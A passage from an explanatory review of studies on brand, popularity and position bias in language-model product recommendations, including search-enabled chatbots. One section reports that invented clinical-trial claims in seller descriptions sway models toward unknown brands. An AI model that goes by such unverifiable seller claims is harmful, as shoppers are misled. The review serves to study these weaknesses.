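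The method takes more time and computing power than generating a single answer, and it can lower quality. GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7 on a quality scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 60.6 to 69.7, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge. None of the tests involved recommending a book or a product.

### Probabilities that repeat but disagree

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, examined the probabilities that models give for choices closer to recommendations, in air travel, restaurants and consumer products. In the main experiment, they described a traveller, named a departure airport, listed 300 US airports and asked the model for the probability that the traveller would choose each destination. They repeated the requests up to 20 times and compared nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

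Within a single model, the most probable destinations settled quickly, but the less probable ones kept changing, especially in small models. For flights from Indianapolis, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters named 19 destinations in one response and 32 over 20 responses. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the count rose from 29 to 100.

Even the top recommendations often differed between models. Llama models of different sizes had the same top five destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions ranged from 0.36 to 0.50, while changes to the prompt, such as a different traveller or season, moved a model's distribution by only 0.13 to 0.33. The choice of model therefore affected the recommendations more than the description of the traveller did. The differences between models were smaller within the Qwen and Mistral families.

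The experiment tested whether the probabilities were repeatable, not whether they matched what real travellers do. The low temperature of 0.2 also made repeated answers more likely. Still, the models' disagreement casts doubt on the idea that stated probabilities recover the frequencies in pretraining text. If they did, models trained on broadly similar text should agree more closely. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment with US states as a proof of concept on a simple task. A shopper can use this kind of prompt to see more options, but "40%" next to a product does not mean it has a 40% chance of being the right one.

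### Do different models give the same answer?

The disagreement over airports seems to conflict with a widely discussed claim that language models have converged. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real open-ended requests to a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical.

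The researchers describe 25 models in detail. When one of these models answered the same request several times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the answers appeared to form two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

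Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what these numbers mean. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and their similarity is typically about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look high. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, a language and a rough length, so Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

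That leaves a smaller but real effect. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas.

The reanalysis also found one dominant answer with a long tail, rather than two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label the comparison in each. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by many rarer images. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. This pattern is hardly less concentrated than two groups, but the difference matters for remedies because the models already produce the alternatives occasionally, and a better prompt might produce them more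 often.

Neither paper can show that the models' answers are narrower than people's, since people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Jiang and colleagues now describe their comparison with unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. A human baseline may be easier to find for recommendations, because forums hold years of replies from before chatbots existed.

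The two teams also differ on what to do. Jiang and colleagues found that a sampling method meant to increase variety left most of the similarity in place, and they consider changes to training crucial to the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the sampling method had never been shown to work, and that rewording the prompt does help. On 12 topics, they tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied.

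With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the share of answers the model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not test whether the answers were still good.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of reward models, which stand in for human raters during preference tuning. The scores matched the human ratings less closely among answers that people considered about equally good, like those in the derivation. A reward model might therefore score one answer above another when people rate them the same. Some of the weaker match is statistical, however, because correlations fall when the ratings barely vary.

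### Training that makes answers more varied

Further training does not have to narrow a model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured variety by the chance that two independent answers match, as in the last row of the table of jokes. They then divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and one below 1 means it is too varied. If the base model told each joke as often as people do, the three jokes would have a ratio of 1.3 with γ at 2 and 2.2 with γ at 5.

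The researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too repetitive, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. With enough human answers to learn from, all four came close to 1. In a second experiment, the researchers used programs that people had written to solve coding problems and measured how similar the programs were. The models started with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both directions.

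Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's match rate and the human one cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If a model has learned the human distribution well, its answers must therefore vary about as much as people's do.

This is compatible with the losses in Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, because those models imitated examples of how a good assistant answers, and such examples may be less varied than a whole population's answers. Preference tuning also doesn't always reduce variety. In earlier work that Skobelev and colleagues review, it made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety when models followed general instructions.

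To get more varied recommendations this way, a developer would need many people's answers to similar requests. The model would then also copy their preference for bestsellers, much as the basic form of Flower copies film viewers' habits.

### A lighthouse keeper called Elias

Language models are known for reusing the same few words in their stories, a habit that is hard to explain by typicality bias alone. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse featured in 51.2%, and a character called Elias in 26.5%. The table shows how often three of the words occurred per million words of text.

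| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The last two columns come from the training data of OLMo 3. Elias is rare in its pretraining text, so exposure there cannot explain why the name dominates. Typicality bias does not easily explain it either. Among equally good answers, this bias raises probabilities to a power, which widens existing leads but never changes the order, so Elias would have to have been the favourite before preference tuning began.

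Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the data for the later training stages, and only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the imitation examples, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This rise fits the idea that the later stages strengthen the pattern, although more than nine in ten of the preferred stories had none of the words. The researchers counted only the preferred story in each pair. Counting the rejected ones too would help show whether the preferences themselves favoured Elias.

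They suggest another explanation but have not tested it. Much of the fiction in the later training data involves copyrighted characters or adult content, and models may learn to avoid both, which would leave quiet stories about lighthouse keepers as the safe choice. Whatever the cause, a few thousand examples late in training seem to have outweighed billions of earlier documents. A default recommendation could arise the same way, in which case counting names in the pretraining text would not reveal it.

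*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested ways to stop models from reusing the same character names, using 20 models and nearly 45,000 stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. Banning lists of names mostly shifted the repetition to other names.

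A more elaborate method worked much better, reducing the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. The model first wrote the story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities. Software chose among the sets and marked down names the model had already used often. Most of the improvement came from asking for the candidate names separately, which cut repetition by 89% even when the software didn't keep count of used names.

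A chatbot company could keep a similar tally of the books its chatbot recommends, though an individual user could not. But almost any name will suit a lighthouse keeper, while a recommended book has to exist and fit the request. The lists of banned names also more than halved the share of characters whose names appear in official name registers. If a ban on bestsellers affected book recommendations in the same way, some of the replacement books would not exist.

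## Skincare brands with identical specifications

When a chatbot writes its own list of candidates, a famous brand may come first because it fits the request, because the model has more information about it, or because its name is easy to generate. Researchers can narrow down the cause by supplying the candidates, with the same facts beside every name. Chu and Hou (2026) did this in *Incumbent Advantage* with skincare products, which buyers can hardly judge before using them.

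### One known name among ten

Each list contained one real product and nine invented ones. The real brands were CeraVe for moisturiser and cleanser, Paula's Choice for exfoliant and EltaMD for sunscreen. A language model made up the other brands, such as SkinCrafters Pro and DermalRay. The researchers discarded any name that had more than 100 Google results or that the tested models associated with a specific product. Within a list, all ten products had the same active ingredient, volume, price, rating (4.5 out of 5) and number of reviews (5,000). Only the names and short neutral descriptions differed. The researchers described the buyer as a 25-year-old programmer with oily, acne-prone skin and asked the models for one recommendation.

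GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, in English and in Chinese. Random choice would have picked it about 67 times. In a repeat with charging cables and batteries, the known brands (Anker and Duracell) were chosen in all 213 valid trials. None of the three models was its developer's strongest, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots.

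In a second experiment, the models chose between the real brand and one invented rival, and the researchers gave each product either good or bad specifications. The models chose the real brand in 96.6% of trials when both products had good specifications and 96.7% when both had bad ones, but in only 3.0% when the real brand had the worse specifications.

### How small an advantage is enough

Chu and Hou then gave the invented brand an advantage in one respect at a time and increased that advantage in four steps. The table shows how often the invented brand won.

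| Advantage in | No advantage | Smallest step | Larger steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 6.0% | 64.3% | 75–77% |
| Price | 3.6% | 66.8% | 79–82% |
| Number of reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% | 87–90% |
| Ingredients | 4.2% | 77.3% | 77–86% |

The researchers estimate that the invented brand would win half the time with 0.075 extra stars, 1.6 times as many reviews or a price 7.3% lower. They found these thresholds by drawing a straight line between the first two columns. For ratings, 50% is about three quarters of the way from 6.0% to 64.3%, so the threshold is three quarters of a 0.1-star step. No trial used a gap that small. Shops usually show ratings to one decimal place, so a 0.1-star lead is the smallest that shoppers would normally see, and it was enough for the invented brand to win most trials.

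The average combines very different results from different models. At the smallest rating step, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Even with bigger rating advantages, it never won more than 42.5% of trials with Claude. The 0.075-star threshold is therefore too high for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and Claude has no such threshold within the range tested.

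Invented brands won 3.6% to 6.0% of the ties in the "no advantage" column, but none of the 670 choices in the first experiment. This apparent contradiction is probably due to the format. The first prompt offered ten products, whereas this one offered two, apparently with an instruction to judge by description, price, rating and number of reviews. Choices between two products also seem to include some noise. In the experiment with good and bad specifications, the invented brand won 4.2% of trials when it was clearly the worse product. If these wins reflected a real attraction to invented brands, nine of them in a list of ten would together have taken roughly 30% of the choices rather than none, assuming that each kept the same odds against the real brand.

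### Why brand explains only 1.2% of the ranking

In another experiment, the models ranked all ten products while the researchers varied the brand, the position in the list and the quality of the specifications (high, medium or low). Over 14,395 trials, specification quality accounted for 82.4% of the variance in rank, list position for 6.5% and brand for 1.2%.

Brand mattered more than the last figure suggests, but mainly at medium quality, where real brands had an average rank of 1.50 and invented ones 5.62. High-quality products came first whether the brand was real or invented, and low-quality products came last or nearly last (9.61 on average for real brands and 9.98 for invented ones).

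A factor's share of the variance is the variance between its group averages divided by the total variance, so it depends on which levels the experimenters include and how far apart those levels are. The next table shows what the shares would be if Chu and Hou had tested only some of the quality levels. These shares are calculated from the six average ranks alone, leaving out list position and random variation.

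| Quality levels included | Product details | Brand | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, medium and low | 91% | 4% | 6% |
| High and low | 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| High and medium | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Medium only | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The models behave the same way in all four rows. The published 1.2% comes from a test in which some products were plainly bad. A real shopping list may contain only decent products with similar ratings, and the brand would then matter far more. Chu and Hou call the brand name a tiebreaker, which fits these ranks well.

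### Bias or a reasonable guess?

Chu and Hou measure brand bias against a baseline in which each of the ten products wins 10% of the time. This treats the brand name as irrelevant, and a careful shopper might disagree. CeraVe has a record outside the listing, while the listing is the only evidence for SkinCrafters Pro. When everything else is equal, even slight extra evidence is a good reason to choose one product, and a consistent shopper would choose it every time. A score of 670 out of 670 can therefore come from a very weak preference. A new company with an equally good product still gets no recommendations.

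The models may also have been penalising unknown names instead of favouring the known one. Chu and Hou reply that overcoming a strong penalty would take a large advantage, whereas a small advantage was enough. They add that rivals with a 0.1-star advantage won 43.4% of trials against Anker and 67.3% against Duracell, a difference that a general penalty on unknown names would not explain. The first argument rules out a large penalty but not a small one, which would break ties just as a small preference does. The second is weaker, because Anker and Duracell faced different rivals in different product categories.

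It is also unclear which model showed the best judgement when the invented brand had a slightly higher rating. If individual ratings typically vary by about one star, a gap of 0.1 stars between two averages, each from 5,000 reviews, is too large to be chance. But the difference is still tiny, and sellers can buy fake reviews, so Claude's reluctance to switch to an unknown brand may be more sensible than GPT-4o-mini's readiness to do so.

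Relying on fame is harder to justify when the model has better information. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked for each river's length separately, and the models' choices often contradicted their own figures. In a set of questions where the more famous item was the right answer exactly half the time, the models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right on that half as on the other. The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, relied more on their own figures when those were reliable. Models of every size used their figures more when asked to reason step by step.

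### Chains, independents and specialist brands

Invented brands are an extreme case, since no buyer could have heard of them either. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) instead had 28 models choose between real hotels in New York, showing them the price, star rating, neighbourhood, guest reviews and other details. It then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each detail affected each model's choices. The regression adds up the weighted differences between two hotels and converts the total into the probability of choosing one over the other.

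Five models picked the first hotel so often that their preferences were impossible to estimate. Eleven of the other 23 preferred all five major chains to an otherwise identical independent hotel, and seven still did after Kireyev accounted for neighbourhood. The largest preference was GPT-5.4's for Wyndham, which multiplied the odds of a booking by about 3.4 after that adjustment. An independent hotel could offset this by being roughly 16% cheaper, judging by the same model's sensitivity to price, although the two estimates come from separate regressions. A brand can therefore influence a choice even when the model has plenty of facts to compare. Kireyev cannot tell whether the models prefer the chains themselves or qualities they associate with them.

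When chatbots choose among well-known brands, they often pick one other than the most famous. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models either to name a brand or to recommend one and then pick it. The most common answer differed between the two requests in 26 of 42 categories. For example, the models named Nike but picked Brooks for running shoes, and named Chrome but picked Firefox for browsers. Different models largely agreed on the new brand, so shoppers would still tend to get the same answer as everyone else.

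Parikh traced the change through the training of three open models. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference tuning, raised the chance of choosing the picked brand over the named one by 11 to 24 percentage points. Typicality bias alone would have the opposite effect, because it favours whatever was already most likely in the base model. Across all 42 categories, preference optimisation tended to help brands that were less likely in the base model, although the correlations were weak (between −0.14 and −0.23).

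The two accounts are compatible if raters consider specialist brands much better answers. In one of the open models, tuning moved the pick 8 points towards the brand that GPT-4o, which had rated the training answers, would recommend. But the preference data contained almost no brand comparisons, so it is unclear how the model learned to favour that brand.

### Position in the list

Position in the list explained more of the variance than brand did in Chu and Hou's ranking experiment, and it had the strongest effect of the misleading cues that Lehmann and colleagues tested. The five models that Kireyev excluded, which were small or older, chose whichever hotel came first in 88% to 100% of cases.

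Stronger models also favour certain positions, though not always the first. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mock shopping page with the products in random order. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner gave only half that increase. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column. For both models, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price, but for Gemini it offset an increase of only 17%.

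Telling the models to ignore position hardly helped, and the effect persisted when they received the products as a plain text list. A better remedy is to repeat the question with the order changed. Kireyev presented each pair of hotels in both orders, so any constant preference for the first hotel cancelled out. A shopper can do the same, and if the recommendation changes with the order, there is probably no strong basis for either choice.

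### Unverified claims of clinical evidence

If any visible difference can break a tie, a seller can break it by writing a better description. Chu and Hou again used pairs of products with identical specifications, but added persuasive text to the invented brand. The "authority" version said that dermatologists had helped develop the product and cited a nonexistent peer-reviewed clinical trial with 120 participants as confirming its effect. The table shows how often the invented brand was then chosen, compared with about 4% without any added text.

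| Added text | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial and dermatologists | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Popularity with other users | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Comparison with more expensive products | 0% | 34% | 3% |
| Limited stock | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Warning about skin damage | 0% | 25% | 2% |

On average, the clinical claim had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3% discount. For Claude, it worked better than any rating advantage in the earlier test, where the invented brand never won more than 42.5% of trials. This is hard to defend as careful judgement, because the claim came from the seller and the models had no way to check it, although a real clinical trial would be more relevant than a slightly higher rating.

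Claude may have treated stronger claims as less credible. When the text added a Stanford partnership, a journal article and an award, the invented brand's wins with Claude fell from 55% to 8.8%. The same text raised them from 69% to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini and to 100% with Gemini.

More honest changes to a description have smaller effects. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a second model rewrote one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but a few had large effects, including one that raised a mouse pad's share by nearly 22 points.

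### When every rival makes the claim

If a claim helps one seller, others will copy it. Chu and Hou returned to lists of ten and gave the authority text to one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands, while the real brand kept its neutral description.

| Invented brands making the claim | Real brand's share | Share for each brand making the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
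| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

In the last row, nine products claim clinical evidence, and the real brand, the only one without the claim, wins almost every time. If the models had treated the claim as good evidence, the real brand should have done badly. The claim seems to work mainly by making one product stand out. The models may also have discounted it because nine listings contained the same text, which would make a human shopper suspicious too. The recovery was nearly complete with Claude (99.4%) and weakest with Gemini (84.9%).

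Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by a certain action but all end up worse off if everyone takes it. As in that dilemma, an invented brand always did better with the claim than without it, however many rivals had already made it. But the invented brands did not end up worse off as a group. Their combined share rose from zero when nobody made the claim to about 6% when all nine did. Chu and Hou also warn that brands without the claim become invisible once others adopt it, since they won none of 1,414 trials, but those brands had won nothing before the claims appeared either. Shoppers are the clearer losers because they can no longer tell a real trial from an invented one.

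### Global and local brands

An earlier paper, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), tested whether models favour international brands over local ones. The researchers had GPT-4o and three small open models complete sentences about shoes, clothes, drinks and electronics. All four tended to connect global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones, although the association was often weak. The prompts labelled each brand as global or local, and the association was usually stronger when the researchers removed the names and kept only the labels. The rarity of local brand names in the training data therefore cannot fully explain the association, since the models also reacted to the word "local".

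In another of the paper's experiments, the user named a home country and asked whether to buy a global or a local brand at the same price. GPT-4o recommended the local brand in 75% of cases, Llama 3 in 85% and Mistral in 76%, while Gemma recommended the global one in 77%. The product also mattered, as GPT-4o recommended global brands of electronics 98% of the time. The paper concludes that naming a country can reverse the preference for global brands. The experiment did not include the same question without a country, so it cannot show how much difference the country made. The prompt also named no actual brands.

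Later work with real companies suggests that naming the country in English is often not enough to get local companies mentioned. In *The Language Blind Spot*, Żatuchin (2026) asked three newer models with web search for the leading companies in an industry and a named market. Asking in a company's home language instead of English raised the share of answers that mentioned the company by 80 percentage points for local companies and 15 points for global ones.

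Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, found a similar effect when he used a connection in Estonia to ask ChatGPT about accounting software. All six answers in Estonian named a local supplier, and none of the six in English did. Two of the English answers gave Estonian tax rules as a reason to choose a local product but listed only foreign ones. For project-management software, no local supplier appeared in any language in any of the four countries he tested. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that measures how AI systems present brands, and the second experiment was small.

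The developer's home country may also affect a model's recommendations. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked three models more than 2,000 questions on ten topics. Gemini and GPT clearly favoured American brands and places, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced.

### Putting comparable facts in the prompt

Someone who already has a few products in mind can reduce a chatbot's bias towards famous brands by giving it the same facts about each one, such as price, rating and number of reviews. Saying which fact matters most also helps. When prompted to give priority to price, the models in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* became much more sensitive to it and less influenced by the shop's "Overall Pick" badge. Facts from a source other than the seller are preferable, because the models in Chu and Hou's tests readily accepted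 invented evidence.

This only helps products that are on the list. Chu and Hou also tried a simple retrieval system that gave the model the five listings whose text best matched the request. When no brand made a clinical claim, the real brand's listing never reached the model, so the brand was never recommended despite its famous name. An unfamiliar brand can also be left out if the chatbot draws up the list itself. For example, a reader could paste in plot summaries of the three lighthouse novels, but would first need to have heard of *An Island*.

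## Brand questions put to chatbots that search the web

Web search could make chatbots less biased toward famous brands, because the results can include recent reviews and the websites of companies too small or too new to feature much in the training data. A search might find a suitable product that the shopper has never heard of. Whether search reduces the bias depends on what the model searches for, which pages come back and how the model uses them.

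### The same questions with search on and off

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar the same Italian shopping questions with and without web search. They collected Google search phrases from Italy, kept those that named no brand, and had a language model turn each into a question such as "Which motorbike liability insurance should I choose?" There were 20 questions in each of four sectors. The researchers asked each one with and without a short description of the buyer and repeated everything ten times, which gave 19,200 answers.

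They measured a brand's popularity by the number of Google searches for its name in Italy, a rough substitute for market share. They fitted a line relating the logarithm of that number to the percentage of answers that mentioned the brand. The slope shows how many more answers in every 100 mention a brand that people search for ten times as often. Across 1,176 brands, the slope was 0.87 with web search off and 0.89 with it on. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.07, so on average web search did not noticeably change the preference for popular brands.

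The table shows the slope with search off, then with search on. An asterisk marks the four of twelve changes that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

| Sector | GPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.71 → 1.52* | 2.95 → 3.25 | 0.06 → 0.97* |
| Fashion and beauty | 1.09 → 0.91 | 1.11 → 1.08 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
| Sport | 1.41 → 1.10 | 1.38 → 1.38 | 0.79 → 0.45* |
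| Travel | 0.70 → 0.54* | 1.04 → 1.06 | 0.21 → 0.31 |

The average combines increases and decreases. Some of these changes may have little to do with bias, because the slope also rises when a system names more brands. Perplexity almost never mentioned an insurer with search off, so its slope for insurance was almost certain to rise when search was turned on.

Gemini's figures are a weak test because it searched in only 44% of the calls where it could. When it did search, its slope was 0.95, compared with 1.34 with search off. Search may have lowered the slope, or Gemini may tend to search when famous brands matter less anyway.

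With search on, brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in their sector. Some of this gap reflects product range rather than favouritism, because the researchers calculated each brand's rate over all the questions in a sector. The sport questions, for example, ranged from treadmills to padel rackets. Adidas makes products for several of these, while Fiido is known for electric bikes. A broad range gives a brand more chances to be a good answer, and probably more Google searches too. This doesn't affect the comparison between search on and search off, which used the same brands and questions.

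Describing the buyer reduced the bias more than search did. Three sentences about the buyer's circumstances, experience and budget lowered the slope from 0.98 to between 0.80 and 0.89, depending on the description. The smallest of the three reductions was not significant.

### Brand names in the search query

One reason search may not help is that the model writes the search queries itself. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, followed this process for 651 questions about home internet in the United States. They used the programming interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini, which reveal the queries. The models were small ones, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With the OpenAI model, an answer took shape in four steps:

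1. The model turned the question into about four short queries. It kept 43% of the user's words and added a brand the user had not named to 28% of the queries.
2. The search tool returned a ranked list of pages, 26 per question on average.
3. The model cited about three of them. It cited 44% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.
4. The model wrote the answer from these pages and from what it had learned in training.

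The researchers asked the model for recommendations with search off to find out which brands it already associated with a question. Those brands appeared in its search queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. If the model responds to a question about the best provider by searching for "Google Fiber vs Spectrum", the pages it finds will be about those two companies, and so will an accurate summary of them, even if the search tool doesn't favor any company. Gemini's queries stayed closer to the user's question, and only 5% added a brand.

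Monaco and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.5's first search, which the model writes before it has seen any results. Of the travel brands that GPT later mentioned, the first search included 45% of those in the most popular fifth and 7% of those in the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. The researchers report a significant difference only for these two sectors, and even in travel the first search left out most of the popular brands, so brand names in the query are only part of the explanation.

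A model can also add a brand from memory in the last step. Chen and Koudas found that no cited page supported 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands the user had not named. Monaco and colleagues, by contrast, found the brand's name in at least one returned source for 95.5% of GPT's mentions, and they could not check the rest. The studies used different models and markets. Chen and Koudas also counted only cited pages, and ChatGPT cited about two per answer and often none. Finding a name on a page doesn't prove that the page prompted the mention, particularly if the model had searched for that name.

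### Bias in the search tool and in the pages

Even a query without brand names could lead to famous products if the search tool ranked their pages higher, or if most pages on the subject discussed the same few brands. The search tools do not seem to favour famous websites. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini and AI Overviews (the summaries Google places above its results) drew on popular websites significantly less than ordinary Google Search did. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports the same for most of the AI search systems it tested. These findings do not rule out a bias towards famous brands, because an obscure review site can still put Sony at the top of its list.

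The kind of site may matter more. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted cited sites into brands' own sites, social sites such as Reddit, and "earned" media, meaning independent publications and review sites. For questions about cars in the United States, earned media made up 82% of the sources cited by a search-enabled version of GPT-4o and 45% of Google's results. For consumer electronics, the figures were 92% and about 52%. Social sites made up around 15% of Google's results in both categories and almost none of GPT-4o's sources.

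This could hurt small brands if professional reviewers mostly cover established products while forum members also mention unusual ones, but the paper didn't compare the brands that appear on the two kinds of site. The preference for earned media also isn't universal. In Chen and Koudas's later data on home internet, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, and 13% of Gemini's went to Reddit.

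### Fifty questions about cola

In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested for what they call "big brand bias". They gave ChatGPT and Perplexity 50 prompts about cola and other soft drinks without naming a brand. They then counted mentions of 20 major brands, such as Coca-Cola and Sprite, and 20 niche ones, such as Moxie and Jones Soda.

| Share of brand mentions | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
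|---|---|---|
| Major brands | 56.3% | 67.9% |
| Niche brands | 12.3% | 5.8% |
| Other brands | 31.4% | 26.3% |

The paper concludes that both systems default to market leaders, but its example prompts include "most popular cola brand", "best selling soda in the world" and "classic soda brands everyone knows". These are requests for well-known brands, so Coca-Cola is a correct answer. To reveal a bias, the prompts would have to request something a niche brand might provide better, such as a less sweet cola or one made with cane sugar. The questions in *The Popular Get More Popular* are better because they are about what to choose rather than what is popular. The test also had no version with search off, so it can't show how search affects the answers.

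### Changing the name on a web page

Monaco and colleagues tested whether names also affect how a model uses the pages it has found. Using 24 of their questions, they gave models five real product pages and changed only the names on one of them. They picked a page that usually ranked near the middle, so that it could move up or down. Search was off, so the experiment tested how models read pages separately from how they find them. The three earlier models and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 38,400 rankings.

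| Names on the page | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Its own brand and product | 3.21 |
| Its own brand, invented product name | 3.35 |
| A better-known real brand, invented product name | 3.41 |
| A less-known real brand, invented product name | 3.46 |
| An invented brand and product name | 3.65 |

The page ranked 0.44 positions lower when it had an invented identity. This effect is much weaker than in the lists of ten skincare products, where the real brand always won. It is probably weaker because these five pages described products that really differed.

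Among real brands, the difference between better-known and less-known ones was not statistically significant, although people typically searched for the better-known brand more than 200 times as often. Some of those searches had little to do with the product in question. For example, the better-known brand was Renault for a cheap car-hire page and Zara for a men's fragrance. Still, the experiment found a penalty for unknown names but no steady advantage for more famous ones, so it cannot explain why mentions kept rising with popularity in the first study.

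The researchers also rewrote the page to make it clearer, smoother or more authoritative without changing any facts. The average gain was 0.02 positions, which could be due to chance. A new company would apparently gain little from rewriting its page this way.

*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much GPT-4o relies on the pages by giving it excerpts from a web search and asking it to rank brands. On average, 16% of the brands in its rankings appeared in none of the excerpts. For questions about SUVs, Toyota lacked support in the excerpts 6% of the time, Cadillac 58% and Infiniti 73%. The model's memory can therefore add less prominent brands as well as market leaders.

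The paper argues that search mostly confirms what the model already believes about well-known brands, but determines the ranking for obscure ones such as Toronto law firms. When two names were swapped throughout the excerpts, the average item moved 2.60 places among well-known brands and 4.63 among obscure ones. The swap alone can't account for these figures, because if two items trade places and the others stay put, the average movement is below two places for a list of any length. Shuffling the excerpts without changing any names moved items by 2.30 and 4.15 places. The rankings of obscure firms were clearly unstable, but that doesn't establish that GPT-4o was following the pages' descriptions of them.

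### When search finds lesser-known products

Better evidence comes from a second market in Chen and Koudas's study, software that helps architecture and engineering firms write proposals. Without search, the OpenAI model named the vendors that the researchers were tracking for only 2% to 16% of the questions. With search, it added a brand to only 3% of its queries and got vendors' names from the first round of results. The odds that an answer named a vendor were about 40 times as high if a cited independent page named it, compared with about four times as high for home internet.

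Search can therefore bring up small companies when the model isn't already biased towards particular brands. This is harder when a small company competes with famous ones, as *An Island* competes with Stedman's bestseller.

Sharma (2026), in *The Discovery Gap*, tested whether chatbots would name 112 start-ups featured on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products. Sharma asked seven questions for each start-up, such as "Recommend some new productivity tools". Perplexity, which searched the web, named 31 of the start-ups at least once, while GPT-4o-mini without search named six. Because the two systems also used different models, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to search.

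Sharma adds that both models almost always recognised the start-ups when he asked about them by name. But he counted any answer containing the product's name as recognition, even "I have no information about" followed by the name. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini left out most of the start-ups because it had no information about them.

### Asking the same question again

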